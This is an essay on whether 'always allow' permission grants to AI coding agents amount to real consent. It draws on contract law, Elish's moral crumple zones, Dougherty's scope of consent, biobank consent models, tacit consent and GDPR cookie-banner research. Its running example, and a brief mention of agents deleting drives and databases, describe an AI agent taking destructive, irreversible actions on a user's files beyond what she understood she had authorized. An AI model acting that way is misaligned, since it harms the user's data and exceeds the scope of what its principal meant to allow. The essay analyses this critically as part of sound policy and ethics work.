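Even a genuine waiver has limits. A patient who tells her surgeon to skip the details of a knee operation hasn't agreed to an operation on her hip. The colleague also made his decision believing that his backup limited the worst that could happen. If the backup was faulty, he agreed to a smaller risk than he actually took.

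### Permission, blame and loss

Ayres and Schwartz compare the duty to read to assumption of risk, a doctrine in accident law. A buyer who could have read the terms but didn't takes the risk that they are bad. This explains how contract law can hold people strictly to terms they didn't read, even though philosophers hesitate to call that consent. The duty to read determines who bears the loss, so a court can make the developer bear it without finding that she agreed to the renaming in any deeper sense.

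Whether the renaming was permissible is a separate question. On most of the accounts above it wasn't, because she neither understood nor expected it. Whether she is to blame is another question, because she could be blameworthy even for something she validly authorized, for example if she had read and understood the command and let the agent rename recordings that a colleague relied on.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) explains why blame tends to fall on the person nearest to an automated system. Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person takes the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology.

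One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they responded wrongly. American news coverage focused on their mistakes, although the manufacturer already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors. Elish notes that under certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Under those rules, a bad handover can only count as the pilot's failure.

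People can defend a permission prompt in the same way, by pointing out that it showed the developer the command and she pressed "yes". But she had much more control than the pilots, since she could take as long as she liked and could have stopped the command with one key. It is fair to blame her for carelessness, but not for deciding to destroy the dates, because she never made that decision. The product's designers share the blame if they knew how rarely users refuse anything after dozens of prompts and still relied on a prompt to stop a harmful command.

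Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. Its operators couldn't see that it was malfunctioning, and investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before most of the public heard about it. A permission prompt, by contrast, shows the user the action beforehand and records her approval, so even a prompt that prevents little harm can shift blame onto her.

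Elish writes about how people perceive blame and leaves legal liability aside. But she warns that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights. For example, a developer who finds sixty of her own approvals in a log may blame herself and never ask whether anyone owes her compensation.

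## Whether a blanket grant is consent to later actions

Suppose the developer read her sixtieth prompt carefully, understood how much `python *` allows, and chose "don't ask again" because she wanted it. She clearly consented to something, but it is much less clear that she consented to having her recordings deleted the next morning.

The scope of a person's consent is the range of actions it permits. In *The Scope of Consent* (2021), Dougherty asks what determines that range. Woodard's review of the book illustrates the problem with a summer house. If the owner agrees that a friend may stay there while she is away, may he also bring his partner or his dog?

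### What she meant, what the words said and what others could tell

One answer is that consent covers whatever the person intended to permit. Consent gives people control over what others may do to them, and choosing whether to consent is worth little if they can't also choose what they consent to.

The developer's intention is hard to determine, though. If she meant to permit any Python command, that included the deletion, even though she never pictured it, but if she meant to permit only more of what she had been approving all afternoon, it didn't. She may not have settled on either, and now that she has lost the recordings, her account of what she was thinking is unreliable.

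Dougherty also objects that people can consent to things they didn't intend. In Woodard's version of the argument, the owner of the summer house says "Please, bring your dog!" while picturing a golden retriever, but the friend's dog is a Labrador. The owner has still consented to the Labrador, even if she privately meant to exclude Labradors.

That suggests judging consent by the words of the grant instead. The program does this when it compares each new command with the stored rule, and by that test the grant plainly covered the deletion. This approach lets both sides check what was agreed. But unlike the owner of the house, who chose her own words, the developer picked an option supplied by the product, with the asterisk already in it.

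The rule's wording also determines only what the program allows, not what the user has consented to. When someone gives a friend a key to their summer house, both know the friend can open every drawer, but neither takes the key as permission to read the letters inside.

Philosophers who emphasize communication in consent usually require understanding as well as words. Dougherty considers and rejects a communication account on which consent covers an action only if the other party correctly understands that the person intends to permit it. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* similarly requires both parties to share an understanding of how the boundaries between them will change. A program that matches text does not understand the developer's intentions, and the people who wrote it do not know that her recordings exist.

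Dougherty's own answer depends on evidence. Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, quotes the principle in full. An action falls within the scope of someone's consent at a given time if and only if three conditions hold:

1. She has given consent and has not revoked it.
2. The reliable evidence available at that time sufficiently supports reading her as intending her consent to apply to this action.
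3. The evidence that the other party would have after making proper checks also supports that reading.

The wording of the consent, local custom and past dealings are all evidence of what a person consented to, and any of them can be outweighed. How strong the evidence must be depends partly on what would happen if the consent were misread.

The evidence is ample for the Python script that counts files but mixed for the deletion. The developer had stored a very broad rule and told the agent to finish tidying the project. But the commands she had approved mostly counted, searched and renamed things, and the loss would be permanent. Asking her would have taken seconds, and she would have said no. The deletion therefore fails the third condition and probably the second, so her rule counted as consent to the counting script but not to the deletion, even though the program treated both Python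 commands the same way.

This seems the best of the three answers for agents, because it makes whoever is about to do something drastic responsible for checking first. Woodard objects that it is extremely demanding, since the person relying on consent must weigh conventions, context, history and personality before acting. She also finds it odd that, on this view, people control whether they consent but not how far their consent reaches. That would be uncomfortable for a user of "always allow", who would know that she had agreed but not what she had agreed to.

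Ichikawa thinks Dougherty conflates two duties. In one of Dougherty's cases, a patient agrees to a procedure in faltering English, and the doctor can't be sure that the patient means to allow a biopsy. On Dougherty's view, the patient has not yet consented to the biopsy, but there would be consent if the doctor learned more about how the patient speaks, even though the patient had done nothing in the meantime. Ichikawa prefers to say that the patient may have consented all along, and that a doctor who does the biopsy without checking is reckless.

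If the developer really had meant to let the agent delete anything, then on Ichikawa's view the people responsible for the agent would have been careless with her files but would not have violated her rights. On Dougherty's view, the deletion could still be outside her consent. On either view, the people responsible should have made sure she consented before the agent deleted the folder.

### The same problem in medical research

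Research ethics has dealt with open-ended permission for decades because of biobanks, which store tissue samples and health data for later studies. Several models of consent have developed because nobody knows, when a sample is donated, what researchers will want to do with it in ten years. The table follows the definitions in Ploug and Holm (2017), *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data*, and takes its account of dynamic consent from *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research*. The right-hand column gives rough equivalents for agents.

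| Model | What the donor agrees to | Nearest equivalent for an agent |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Specific | One research project at a time | A prompt for every action |
| Broad | Categories of research | A rule for one kind of work |
| Blanket | All future research | `python *`, or no prompts at all |
| Dynamic | Whatever she currently selects in an online system, where she can add, change or pause permissions | A settings page she keeps returning to |
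| Meta | Her own choice of specific, broad or blanket consent, or refusal, for each type of data or research | Choosing in advance which kinds of action need a prompt |

Blanket consent has none of the restrictions on risk, governance and ethical review that usually come with broad consent (*Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI*).

Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues (2019), in *Broad consent for biobanks is best*, report the standard objection to broad consent, which is that informed consent requires knowing how the samples will be used, and donors can't know that when they enrol. Hofmann (2009), in *Broadening consent—and diluting ethics?*, attacks the usual defences of broad consent, including its claimed benefits, low risk and respect for autonomy. He argues that the conditions its supporters attach are either strict enough to stop all research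 or too weak to deal with the real problems. He thinks broad consent can hide serious ethical issues and threaten trust in research, but he accepts that people can authorize future research on material they donate.

Some patients worry that broad consent isn't informed. One person interviewed for *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* couldn't make an informed decision because "I don't know enough about what's happening". A developer who always allows `python *` has the same problem, because the commands this rule will permit don't exist yet.

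Sheehan (2011), in *Can Broad Consent be Informed Consent?*, replies that people may validly choose to let others decide. A homeowner who tells a builder to pick the tiles doesn't know which tiles she will get, but she knows which decision she has handed over and to whom. The article *Dynamic consent* adds that if broad consent were never informed enough, researchers would have to turn it down even from donors who had thought about it and wanted to give it. Critics quoted in *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments* call such restrictions paternalistic.

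Members of the public seem to agree with Sheehan, at least in one case. *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs* found that people judged both broad and specific information sufficient for valid consent, though they rated specific information somewhat higher. Their view of the donor's autonomy depended more on whether the eggs were used as she wished. Participants were judging a described case, so the finding doesn't show how donors would feel about their own eggs.

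### Delegating and stopping interruptions

Sheehan's reply works only if the user has handed over a decision. Two users can store the same rule for different reasons. One has watched the agent for months, thinks it chooses scripts about as well as she would, and wants it to work without interruption. The other just wants the prompts to stop, and it isn't obvious that she has also decided to let the agent choose scripts.

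A poor reason for consenting doesn't cancel the consent. A donor who ticks "all research" to avoid more letters has still agreed to research. But the reason is evidence of how much the consent covers. If a user chose "always allow" only to get fewer interruptions, it is harder to read her grant as covering bolder steps, because she had no particular wish for the agent to take them.

To distinguish the interrupted user from the delegator, one can imagine an option that stops the prompts and makes the agent skip anything unusual. The interrupted user would gladly take it, but the delegator would turn it down because she wants the unusual work done too.

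Product labels blur this difference. "Always allow" gives permission, while "Yes, and don't ask again" permits one command and tells the program to stop prompting. The program stores the same kind of rule for both.

### Choosing how to be asked

Ploug and Holm propose meta consent, which lets people decide for each kind of use whether they want to be asked. It is meant to avoid both uninformed blanket consent and endless requests. They tested it with a smartphone app in Denmark, which 221 of the 1,000 people invited completed. The labels on its four options would be familiar to users of AI agents: "Never allowed", "Ask always", "Ask rarely" and "Always allowed". The app also estimated how many future requests each person's choices would produce.

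| Use of health data | Never allowed | Ask always | Ask rarely | Always allowed |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Public research | 1.4% | 29.9% | 23.5% | 45.2% |
| Private non-commercial research | 1.8% | 51.1% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Private commercial research | 4.1% | 62.0% | 18.6% | 15.4% |

The same 221 people answered for every row, so at least 71 of them wanted researchers to ask every time about commercial research but not about public research. A single "always allow" setting would have contradicted what those people wanted in one of the two cases. The median user spent a little over four minutes in the app, and 89% thought it important to offer such choices.

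More than three-quarters of participants said the choices were easy to understand, which is encouraging, but Ploug and Holm didn't test their understanding. People who agree to try a consent app are also probably more interested in consent than most people.

Meta consent also does not resolve the original objection. *Ethical Issues in Consent for the Reuse of Data* cites Manson's criticism that it doesn't make future uses any easier to know. Someone who picks "Always allowed" has given blanket consent, and she learns nothing from the extra menu about what those uses will be. Ploug and Holm reply that general information about future research is enough for many people, and that those who want more can choose to receive specific consent requests.

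For agents, the proposal needs categories that users understand and software can recognize, such as "commercial research." "Python commands" is a poor category because it groups actions that most people would want to treat differently.

### The safeguards behind broad consent

Defenders of broad consent usually require more than the donor's signature. *Participatory Disease Surveillance Systems* gives two conditions for accepting it: an ethics committee or similar body must approve every new study, and donors must be able to withdraw at any time. It also calls for regular updates to donors and for new consent whenever the research changes. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* describes broad consent as consent to governance, meaning that the donor trusts a committee to decide on studies instead of approving them personally.

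An agent's standing grant has few of these protections. Broad consent is limited to the research purposes described in the form, but a grant for `python *` specifies neither purpose nor effect, so by the standards of research ethics it is blanket consent. A rule for `npm test *` is closer to broad consent, since running tests is at least a recognizable kind of work.

Oversight is weaker still. Claude Code's Manual mode has nothing like a committee that considers each new use of a rule on its merits.

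Withdrawal is the one safeguard that Claude Code clearly provides, but it protects a user less than it protects a donor. A study can take months to plan, so a donor has time to hear about it and withdraw. An agent can write and run a script in seconds, and withdrawing the rule afterward doesn't restore a folder the script deleted.

Ploug and Holm want people to get regular reminders to revisit their old choices, but nothing prompted the developer to look at her rule again.

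United States research rules suggest how narrow an accepted form of broad consent can be. According to *Understanding Broad Consent* (Maloy and Bass, 2020), the federal rules have recognized it since January 2019, but only for storing, maintaining and reusing identifiable information and samples. Donors can't use it to agree in advance to whatever else future researchers might want to do, whereas a standing grant to an agent can cover new and irreversible changes to the user's files.

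This comparison may be unfair to agents. Committees exist partly because researchers' interests can conflict with donors', and many donors gain nothing from the research. The developer's agent was doing her own work, at her request. People give cleaners their house keys without a committee's oversight, and nobody thinks their consent is defective.

A homeowner relies on a cleaner to know that cleaning the house doesn't include destroying the photo albums. If an agent reliably recognized such limits, a wide grant would need fewer outside safeguards. Agents have deleted drives and databases, which is a reason not to assume that they recognize these limits reliably.

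### Whether silence renews the grant

Some weeks later, the rule is still in the settings file, though the developer could have deleted it at any time. This might seem like continuing agreement, and political philosophers have long made similar arguments about citizens who stay in a country.

Silence can be consent. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, gives the example of a chairman who announces at a board meeting that the next one will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections. If the members stay silent, they have agreed to the change, just as firmly as if they had said "aye". This is tacit consent, which a person expresses by not doing something. Simmons sets five conditions for it:

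1. It is clear that the situation calls for consent, and the person knows this.
2. She has a reasonable period in which to object, and knows how to.
3. She can tell when it will be too late to object.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting won't have extremely bad consequences for her.

An "always allow" rule that the user has not revoked does well on Simmons's last two conditions for treating silence as consent. She can delete the rule with a short command, and she will then see some extra prompts. Simmons accepts that silence can still count as consent when objecting would cause minor discomfort, such as nervousness about speaking to the chairman. The folder permissions in Claude Cowork would have failed the fourth condition, because Michael and Roesner could not withdraw them inside the app.

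The rule fails the other three. Nobody has asked the developer whether she wants to keep it, so her silence is not a reply, and she may have forgotten the rule exists. She has no chance to object to a particular command because it runs without notice, and by the time she learns of a deletion it is too late. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly limits tacit consent to morally significant choices made in clear situations, and leaving a forgotten rule in a file is not much of a choice.

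The developer's silence does leave a valid grant in force, because consent generally lasts until someone revokes it, as Dougherty's first condition assumes. She can't complain about an ordinary file count merely because she hasn't thought about the rule since she approved it. But her silence can't widen the grant, and it can't validate one she never really gave because she clicked without reading.

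In Simmons's account, some acts "imply consent" without being consent, which could also explain why a user might owe something for her inaction. Many writers think a person who joins a baseball game may be bound by the umpire's decisions even though she never agreed to them, perhaps because she takes the benefits of the game. Similarly, a developer who has enjoyed months of uninterrupted work under a rule might have to accept some of the resulting losses, but that wouldn't mean she had permitted the actions that caused them.

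### After the agent changes

A grant can also outlast the situation in which the user gave it. Suppose the developer allowed `python *` when her agent's model wrote scripts of three or four lines, and an update later replaced that model with one that writes whole programs. Her rule still applies, whatever the new model writes.

On Dougherty's principle, whether consent covers an action depends on what the evidence supports at the time of the action. Users of a commercial agent expect updates, so a user's consent probably covers routine work by a somewhat better model. It is harder to argue that it covers a kind of program she had never seen the agent write.

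Ichikawa's criticism of the principle is a reason not to go too far in this direction. He imagines a doctor with a foreign degree and a local licence, whose patients may be prejudiced against foreign training. Dougherty's view seems to imply that the doctor must find out whether each patient minds, and that operating without finding out is assault. Most people would reject that, and they would also reject the idea that every model update cancels every permission. But the doctor's licence shows that a competent authority has checked the doctor's skills. Whether a new model deserves the same trust depends on what its maker tested and whether the tests covered work similar to the user's.

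New tools cause a similar problem. Suppose a user has allowed every tool from a calendar service's MCP server, and the service later adds one that deletes entire calendars. The rule's wording covers the new tool. The user could not have had it in mind when she set the rule, though she might have meant to allow anything the service offered. A new tool that lists public holidays would not raise this doubt. In research, a change as large as adding the deletion tool would be a reason to ask the donor for consent again.

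A rule's effect can change even when its wording and the tool stay the same. For example, `npm test` runs whatever test script the project defines, so if someone edits that script, an existing permission to run `npm test` also covers the edited version.

Forgetting a grant doesn't revoke it, any more than forgetting a promise releases someone from it, but it does make the grant weaker evidence of what the user wants now. A rule she stored yesterday while tidying a project is fairly good evidence of what she would allow in today's tidying. A year later, when the repository holds customer records and three colleagues work in it, the rule is little evidence of whether she would want a script to rewrite those records.

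A user's reason for choosing "always allow" affects which later changes matter most. If she delegated because she trusted a particular agent's judgment, a new model removes part of the basis for that trust, even if the commands look the same. If she wanted to stop the interruptions, she was relying on the commands being routine. In that case, a new model that keeps writing the same short scripts changes little, but a deletion would be outside her grant even if the old model had written it.

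## GDPR consent rules and cookie-banner fatigue

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Regulation (EU) 2016/679 (2016), specifies whether silence can count as consent, how easy consent must be to withdraw, and what a company must do when its purposes for processing data change. Cookie banners have since tested those rules on people who face similar requests every day. But the permission an agent requests is usually different from the consent the GDPR regulates.

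### Authorizing an agent and consenting to a company

When the developer approves a command, she lets her own agent act on her files. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a data subject, the person the data is about, consents to processing by a controller, the organization that decides why and how to process it. Processing includes almost anything done to the data, such as reading, sending or deleting it.

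Many of the developer's approvals have nothing to do with the GDPR. A script that counts lines of code, for example, needn't touch personal data. Even when a tool call involves personal data, the company that receives it may not need consent, which is one of six lawful bases for processing. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data regulators, explains in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) that consent is the wrong basis for data a company needs to perform a contract. If an agent books a flight, the passenger's click on "Allow" lets the agent send her name to the airline, but the airline can use the name because it needs it to perform the contract.

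A single click can authorize an agent's tool calls and also be treated as consent to the use of personal data. Suppose an agent asks to connect to a user's fitness tracker, and the company behind the agent also wants to rely on her consent to use her heart-rate readings to choose advertisements. If one "Always allow" button covers both, it may be adequate for the tool calls but not for the advertising, where consent must meet the GDPR's conditions. Because heart-rate readings are health data, that consent would also have to be explicit, meaning that she expressly states her agreement.

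A user can't consent on behalf of the people who email her. Article 4(11) defines consent as the data subject's agreement to the processing of data "relating to him or her". If a friend emails her about his illness, her agent can open the email, but the information is about the friend. A company that needs consent to use that information needs it from him.

This doesn't make it unlawful for the agent to read the email. The GDPR exempts what people do for purely personal or household purposes, so the user may have software summarize the email. The exemption doesn't cover the company that supplies the software, which needs its own lawful basis for anything it does as a controller. The company may claim a "legitimate interest", which it must weigh against the friend's interests and rights, but that isn't enough by itself for health data. If the user uses the agent for her job, the household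 exemption no longer applies, and her employer normally needs a lawful basis.

### The conditions for valid consent

Article 4(11) requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. In *Consent under GDPR* (2026), a short summary of its guidance, the EDPB stresses that consent is invalid if any of these four conditions is not met. Under Article 7, the controller must also be able to prove consent, and people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it.

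Under Recital 42 in the GDPR's preamble, consent is freely given only if a person can refuse or withdraw it without detriment. Under Recital 43, consent is presumed not to be free if a service requires it unnecessarily, or if people can't consent separately to different uses of their data where appropriate. The EDPB's example is a photo-editing app that works only if users turn on location tracking and accept targeted advertising. Editing a photo requires neither, so their consent is invalid. Employees can rarely give their employer free consent either, because they may fear the consequences of refusing.

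The GDPR requires consent to be specific, which means it must be given for a stated purpose. A purpose such as "improving users' experience" is usually too vague. One consent can cover many operations if they all serve the same purpose, but a new purpose needs new consent unless the controller has another lawful basis. The EDPB gives the example of a cable network that uses subscribers' viewing habits, with their consent, to suggest films. If the network later wants to let other companies use the same data to target advertisements, it has to ask again.

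For consent to be informed, a person must know at least who the controller is, what each processing operation is for, what type of data is involved, and that she can withdraw consent. Controllers must use language that an average person can easily understand.

The fourth condition, that consent be unambiguous, requires a deliberate action. Swiping a bar can count if the screen makes clear what the user agrees to by swiping, but scrolling through a page can't, because people also scroll for other reasons.

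Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice show how these conditions work. In *Planet49* (2019), a company ran an online lottery whose entry page had a pre-ticked box accepting advertising cookies, small files that a website stores on a visitor's device, often to recognize the visitor later. The Court held that leaving the box ticked wasn't consent, because it didn't show whether the entrant had agreed. She might not have read the text beside the box or even noticed the box. Pressing the button to enter the lottery didn't count as consent to the cookies either. The National Law Review reports that Germany's Federal Supreme Court relied on this decision in May 2020 to reject opt-out consent for cookies that build advertising profiles.

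*Orange Romania* (2020) concerned a phone company that kept copies of its customers' identity documents. The contracts stated that customers had consented to this, and sales staff ticked the consent box before the customers signed. Customers who refused had to say so on a separate form. The Court held that a signed contract doesn't prove consent if the company ticked the box itself, if the wording could mislead customers into thinking they had to agree to get the service, or if the extra form unduly restricted their freedom to refuse. In American contract law, by contrast, a signature usually binds people to terms they haven't read.

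### What the law does about unread requests

The EDPB acknowledged in 2020 that people get so many consent requests that they stop reading them, which it calls "click fatigue". It considers this a particular risk because companies typically ask for consent to do things that would otherwise be unlawful. In its view, the GDPR requires controllers to find ways to tackle the problem.

A click can be valid consent even if the user hasn't read the notice, because most of the conditions concern how the company asks. The company must put clear information in front of the user and get a deliberate action from her, but it doesn't normally have to prove that she read anything. The EDPB comes close to requiring such proof when the company's identity or purpose appears only in a further layer of a notice. The company will then find it difficult to show that consent was informed unless it can show that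 the user opened that layer. A tired person who clicks "Accept" on a clear banner has probably given legally valid consent, even if she hasn't authorized anything under the stricter moral accounts.

Under Recital 32, consent requests should not be "unnecessarily disruptive", but the requirement to separate consent by purpose adds choices to each request. The EDPB accepts that a request may have to interrupt people to be effective.

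Under the GDPR, a company can in principle ask for consent once and not ask again until the purpose changes. Consent has no fixed expiry date, and the EDPB only recommends refreshing it "at appropriate intervals". People see so many banners partly because each website asks separately, and partly because websites can ask again on the next visit after someone refuses.

### Tired users and tilted designs

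A person may click "Accept" because she is tired of banners or because the designer made refusing difficult. The best-known banner experiments varied the design, so they are better evidence of manipulation than of fatigue.

In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) ran three experiments with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. Visitors were more likely to respond to a notice in the lower part of the screen, especially on the left. More of them accepted tracking when given a yes-or-no choice than when asked to allow it for each category or company. Pre-selected options also had a large effect. Utz and colleagues believed the GDPR requires websites to ask separately for each purpose and leave every box unticked. They estimated that under those conditions, fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively consent to the use of third parties.

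This doesn't show that 99.9% of people object to tracking, because many visitors ignore a notice or leave its settings unchanged. Their inaction counts as refusal if the box starts unticked and as acceptance if it starts ticked. Neither result is good evidence of what people want, but only the pre-ticked box gives a company permission that visitors may never have meant to give.

In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) examined consent pop-ups on 680 popular UK websites that used one of the five leading suppliers. Only 11.8% of the sites met three minimum requirements: consent by an explicit action, refusal as easy as acceptance, and no pre-ticked boxes. They then tested eight common designs on 40 people. Removing the "reject" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while putting more detailed choices there lowered it by 8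 to 20 points. Whether the pop-up blocked the page or sat at its edge made no difference to consent.

Forty people is a small group, so the exact size of these effects is uncertain, but their direction is what one would expect if people just want the box to go away. They choose the quickest option, and the designer decides whether that option accepts or rejects tracking. Manipulation and the number of banners need different remedies. A regulator can deal with the manipulation by requiring a "reject" button as prominent as "accept", but people would still face a great many banners.

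A banner's design can also affect later decisions. In *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions*, Bielova, Litvine and colleagues (2024) tested six banner designs on 3,947 people in France. Highlighting the option to decline substantially affected people's choices, and the designs they had seen continued to influence them when they later saw neutral banners. The study covered only a short period, but it suggests that habits formed in response to other companies' unfair requests can affect how people respond to a fair one.

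Companies can also repeat requests deliberately to wear users down. The EDPB's 2023 guidelines on deceptive design in social media list "continuous prompting", in which a platform keeps asking for data or consent until users give in.

Websites may collect a person's data even after she reads the cookie banner and refuses. *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (Bouhoula et al., 2024) examined 97,000 websites popular in the EU. Of those that let visitors refuse, 65.4% probably collected their data anyway. Claude Code handles refusals better because its program enforces them regardless of the model's output.

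The agent's prompts still favor acceptance somewhat, as the banners do, because a lasting grant takes one keystroke while a lasting ban requires editing the settings. The 22-point effect that Nouwens and colleagues found can't be applied to coding agents, whose users want most of what the agent proposes. But a tired user's only quick way to stop the prompts is to grant lasting permission.

### Answering once, in the browser

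One way to reduce the number of banners is to let people set their consent choices in their browser and make websites respect them. More than 15 years ago, several browsers introduced a setting called Do Not Track, which told websites that the user didn't want to be tracked. The advertising industry ignored it, as the German news site netzpolitik.org recounts in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*.

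Global Privacy Control, a newer signal available since 2020, tells a website not to sell the user's data or share it with third parties. *Digital Omnibus Proposal Could Finally End Europe's Cookie Banner Problem* (Kollnig, 2026) reports that twelve US states require companies to honour it and that California will require every browser to offer such a signal by January 2027. Kollnig, who has worked on this kind of technology himself, argues that online advertising hasn't collapsed as a result. The American signal is narrower than a European one would be, since it covers only selling and sharing.

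Germany took a weaker approach. Its law provides for consent-management services that store people's choices for individual websites, but a government ordinance lets websites ignore them. By mid-2026, the federal data protection commissioner had certified only one such service.

The European Commission proposed a binding version on 19 November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a bill that would amend several digital laws. Its stated aims included limiting "consent fatigue", as White notes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The proposed Article 88b would have required websites to accept choices that people made through their browser, operating system or another program. According to Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act*, browser makers would have had to let users grant or refuse consent this way. News media would have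 been exempt, to protect their advertising income.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, rejected the browser signal in its negotiating position, announced on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany and France had opposed the signal, warning of harm to the European economy, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Germany still voted against the Council's position, partly because it wanted an assessment of the likely effects first. Austria and Estonia also voted against it.

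| | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Choice sent by the browser | Binding on most websites | Removed |
| Wait before asking again after a refusal | At least six months | At least four months |
| Cookies that need no consent | More than today | More than today, including some for audience measurement and device security |
| Where the rules would sit | Mostly in the GDPR | In the ePrivacy Directive |

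Cookie banners stem from the ePrivacy Directive, a 2002 law that predates the GDPR. According to The Capitol Forum's *EU Cookie Banner Cleanup Plan Faces Conflicting Pushback*, a 2009 revision replaced the right to opt out of cookies with an opt-in requirement. The GDPR defines the consent that the directive requires.

The Council's version would still reduce repeated requests. Users could refuse with one click, as KOSMO's *Datenschutz oder Profit* reports, and the website couldn't ask again for the same purpose for at least four months. But the refusal would bind only that provider, according to Playtech's *UE vrea să elimine o parte dintre mesajele enervante*, so another provider's website could still show a banner.

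None of this was law in December 2026. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a law firm's update dated November 24, notes that negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position. Members of the Parliament had proposed 1,840 amendments, and Rudl expects a position in February 2027. The Council wants national cookie measures not to apply until 24 months after the regulation is adopted, which would be 2029 at the earliest.

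The Commission published a separate Digital Omnibus on AI on the same day, which is in force. The EU adopted it on 29 June 2026, as the Society for Computers & Law reports in *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. It postponed duties for high-risk AI systems and did not change the cookie rules.

### Whether one signal can be specific enough

A browser setting could let people answer once, carefully, instead of carelessly answering sixty cookie banners, but that single answer might be too vague. In 2020, the EDPB mentioned browser settings as a possible remedy for click fatigue, provided that users can choose separately for each purpose and that the information names the controllers. A general "yes" to tracking on every future website can't meet that condition, because neither the user nor the browser knows yet who the controllers will be.

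A general "no" doesn't have this problem because the GDPR sets conditions only for consent. A person can refuse every tracker on the internet without knowing anything about them, and Global Privacy Control signals this kind of refusal. In the EU, silence already counts as a "no" wherever the law requires consent, so the main benefit of such a signal there would be to stop consent prompts from appearing.

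The Commission's proposal tried to avoid the problem by having people manage their choices for each website, without a blanket refusal of all tracking. This makes consent more specific but reduces the time the signal was meant to save. The European consumer organization BEUC (2026) supports automated signals if they offer "informed, specific and granular choices". EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, accepts the aim of making refusals last longer but wants strict conditions on the signals so that they don't become another layer of tracking.

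Publishers object to the browser signal for another reason. In *Press Publishers Slam EU Digital Omnibus Council Deal* (2026), the European Publishers Council welcomed its removal because the signal would have given browser makers more control over publishers' relations with their readers. The group has advertising income to protect, but its concern is reasonable. Whoever designs the browser setting chooses its default and wording, and the banner experiments suggest that both would affect millions of answers at once.

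The difference between a general "yes" and a general "no" is a reason to make a lasting refusal at least as easy as a lasting grant for AI agents. A user who bans an agent from sending email doesn't have to foresee every message it might write. If the ban is too broad, she loses some convenience and can lift it.

### "Always allow" under the GDPR's conditions

Most standing grants don't have to meet the GDPR's conditions for consent, but some do, such as when a user chooses "always allow" for an agent's email tool and the company behind the agent treats that click as her consent to use her messages for its own purposes. The conditions are also a useful test for the other grants.

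Of the GDPR's requirements for consent, her click most clearly meets the one that consent be unambiguous. She deliberately pressed a labelled button, whereas the lottery entrants in *Planet49* had only left a pre-ticked cookie box unchanged. An accidental click would not meet this requirement.

Whether she chose freely depends on what happens if she refuses. Seeing another prompt next time is a nuisance, but hardly the coercion or substantial extra cost that the EDPB gives as examples of detriment. The company's case is weaker if one button covers both the email connection and the company's own use of the messages, because she can't accept one and refuse the other. It is also weaker if her employer requires her to use the agent and relies on her consent.

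An "always allow" grant is clearly not specific enough for GDPR consent, because it names a tool rather than a purpose. An agent could use the same email tool to answer invitations or to compile a profile of everyone the user writes to. But the GDPR doesn't require a prompt for every action. Consent to "read my email to keep my calendar up to date" could cover thousands of tool calls, since they all serve one purpose.

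She also isn't properly informed if the prompt shows only the tool's name and a button. It would have to tell her who will use the data, what for, and that she can withdraw consent. In *Planet49*, the Court added that the information must let users easily determine the consequences of consenting, which would be hard with the developer's `python *` grant.

Some agent products make permission harder to withdraw than to give. When people consent with one click or keystroke, the EDPB requires withdrawal to be equally easy and possible in the same interface. It rejects, for example, a festival that takes consent with one click online but makes customers phone a call centre in business hours to withdraw it. Claude Code's `/permissions` command lets users withdraw permission in the same interface, though finding and deleting a rule takes longer than the keystroke that created it. Michael and Roesner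 couldn't revoke folder permissions inside Claude Cowork, so those permissions would fail the EDPB's requirement if a controller relied on them as the basis for its processing. The consent mechanism then wouldn't comply with the GDPR, even for users who never tried to withdraw.

The company would also have to prove that the user consented. The EDPB suggests keeping a record of the session and a copy of the information the user saw, and says it isn't enough to point to a correctly configured website. A settings file containing `python *` shows that a rule exists, but not what the prompt looked like when the user accepted it.

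An authorization can also outlast the user's consent. According to the EDPB, consent is no longer valid once the processing has changed considerably. If an update lets the email tool pass messages to a new partner for a new purpose, the user's consent doesn't cover this, but the stored rule may keep authorizing the tool's calls.

Regulators have said little about agent permission prompts. The EDPB's 2026 summary illustrates its rules with a photo app, a cookie wall and a scrolling web page, but has no example involving an agent. The UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (2026), discusses agents more directly in *ICO tech futures: Agentic AI*, which isn't formal guidance. The ICO says organizations remain responsible for data protection when they use agents. A standing grant for a whole tool makes two of the risks it lists more likely: purposes set so broadly that they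 allow open-ended tasks, and agents that process more personal information than a task needs.

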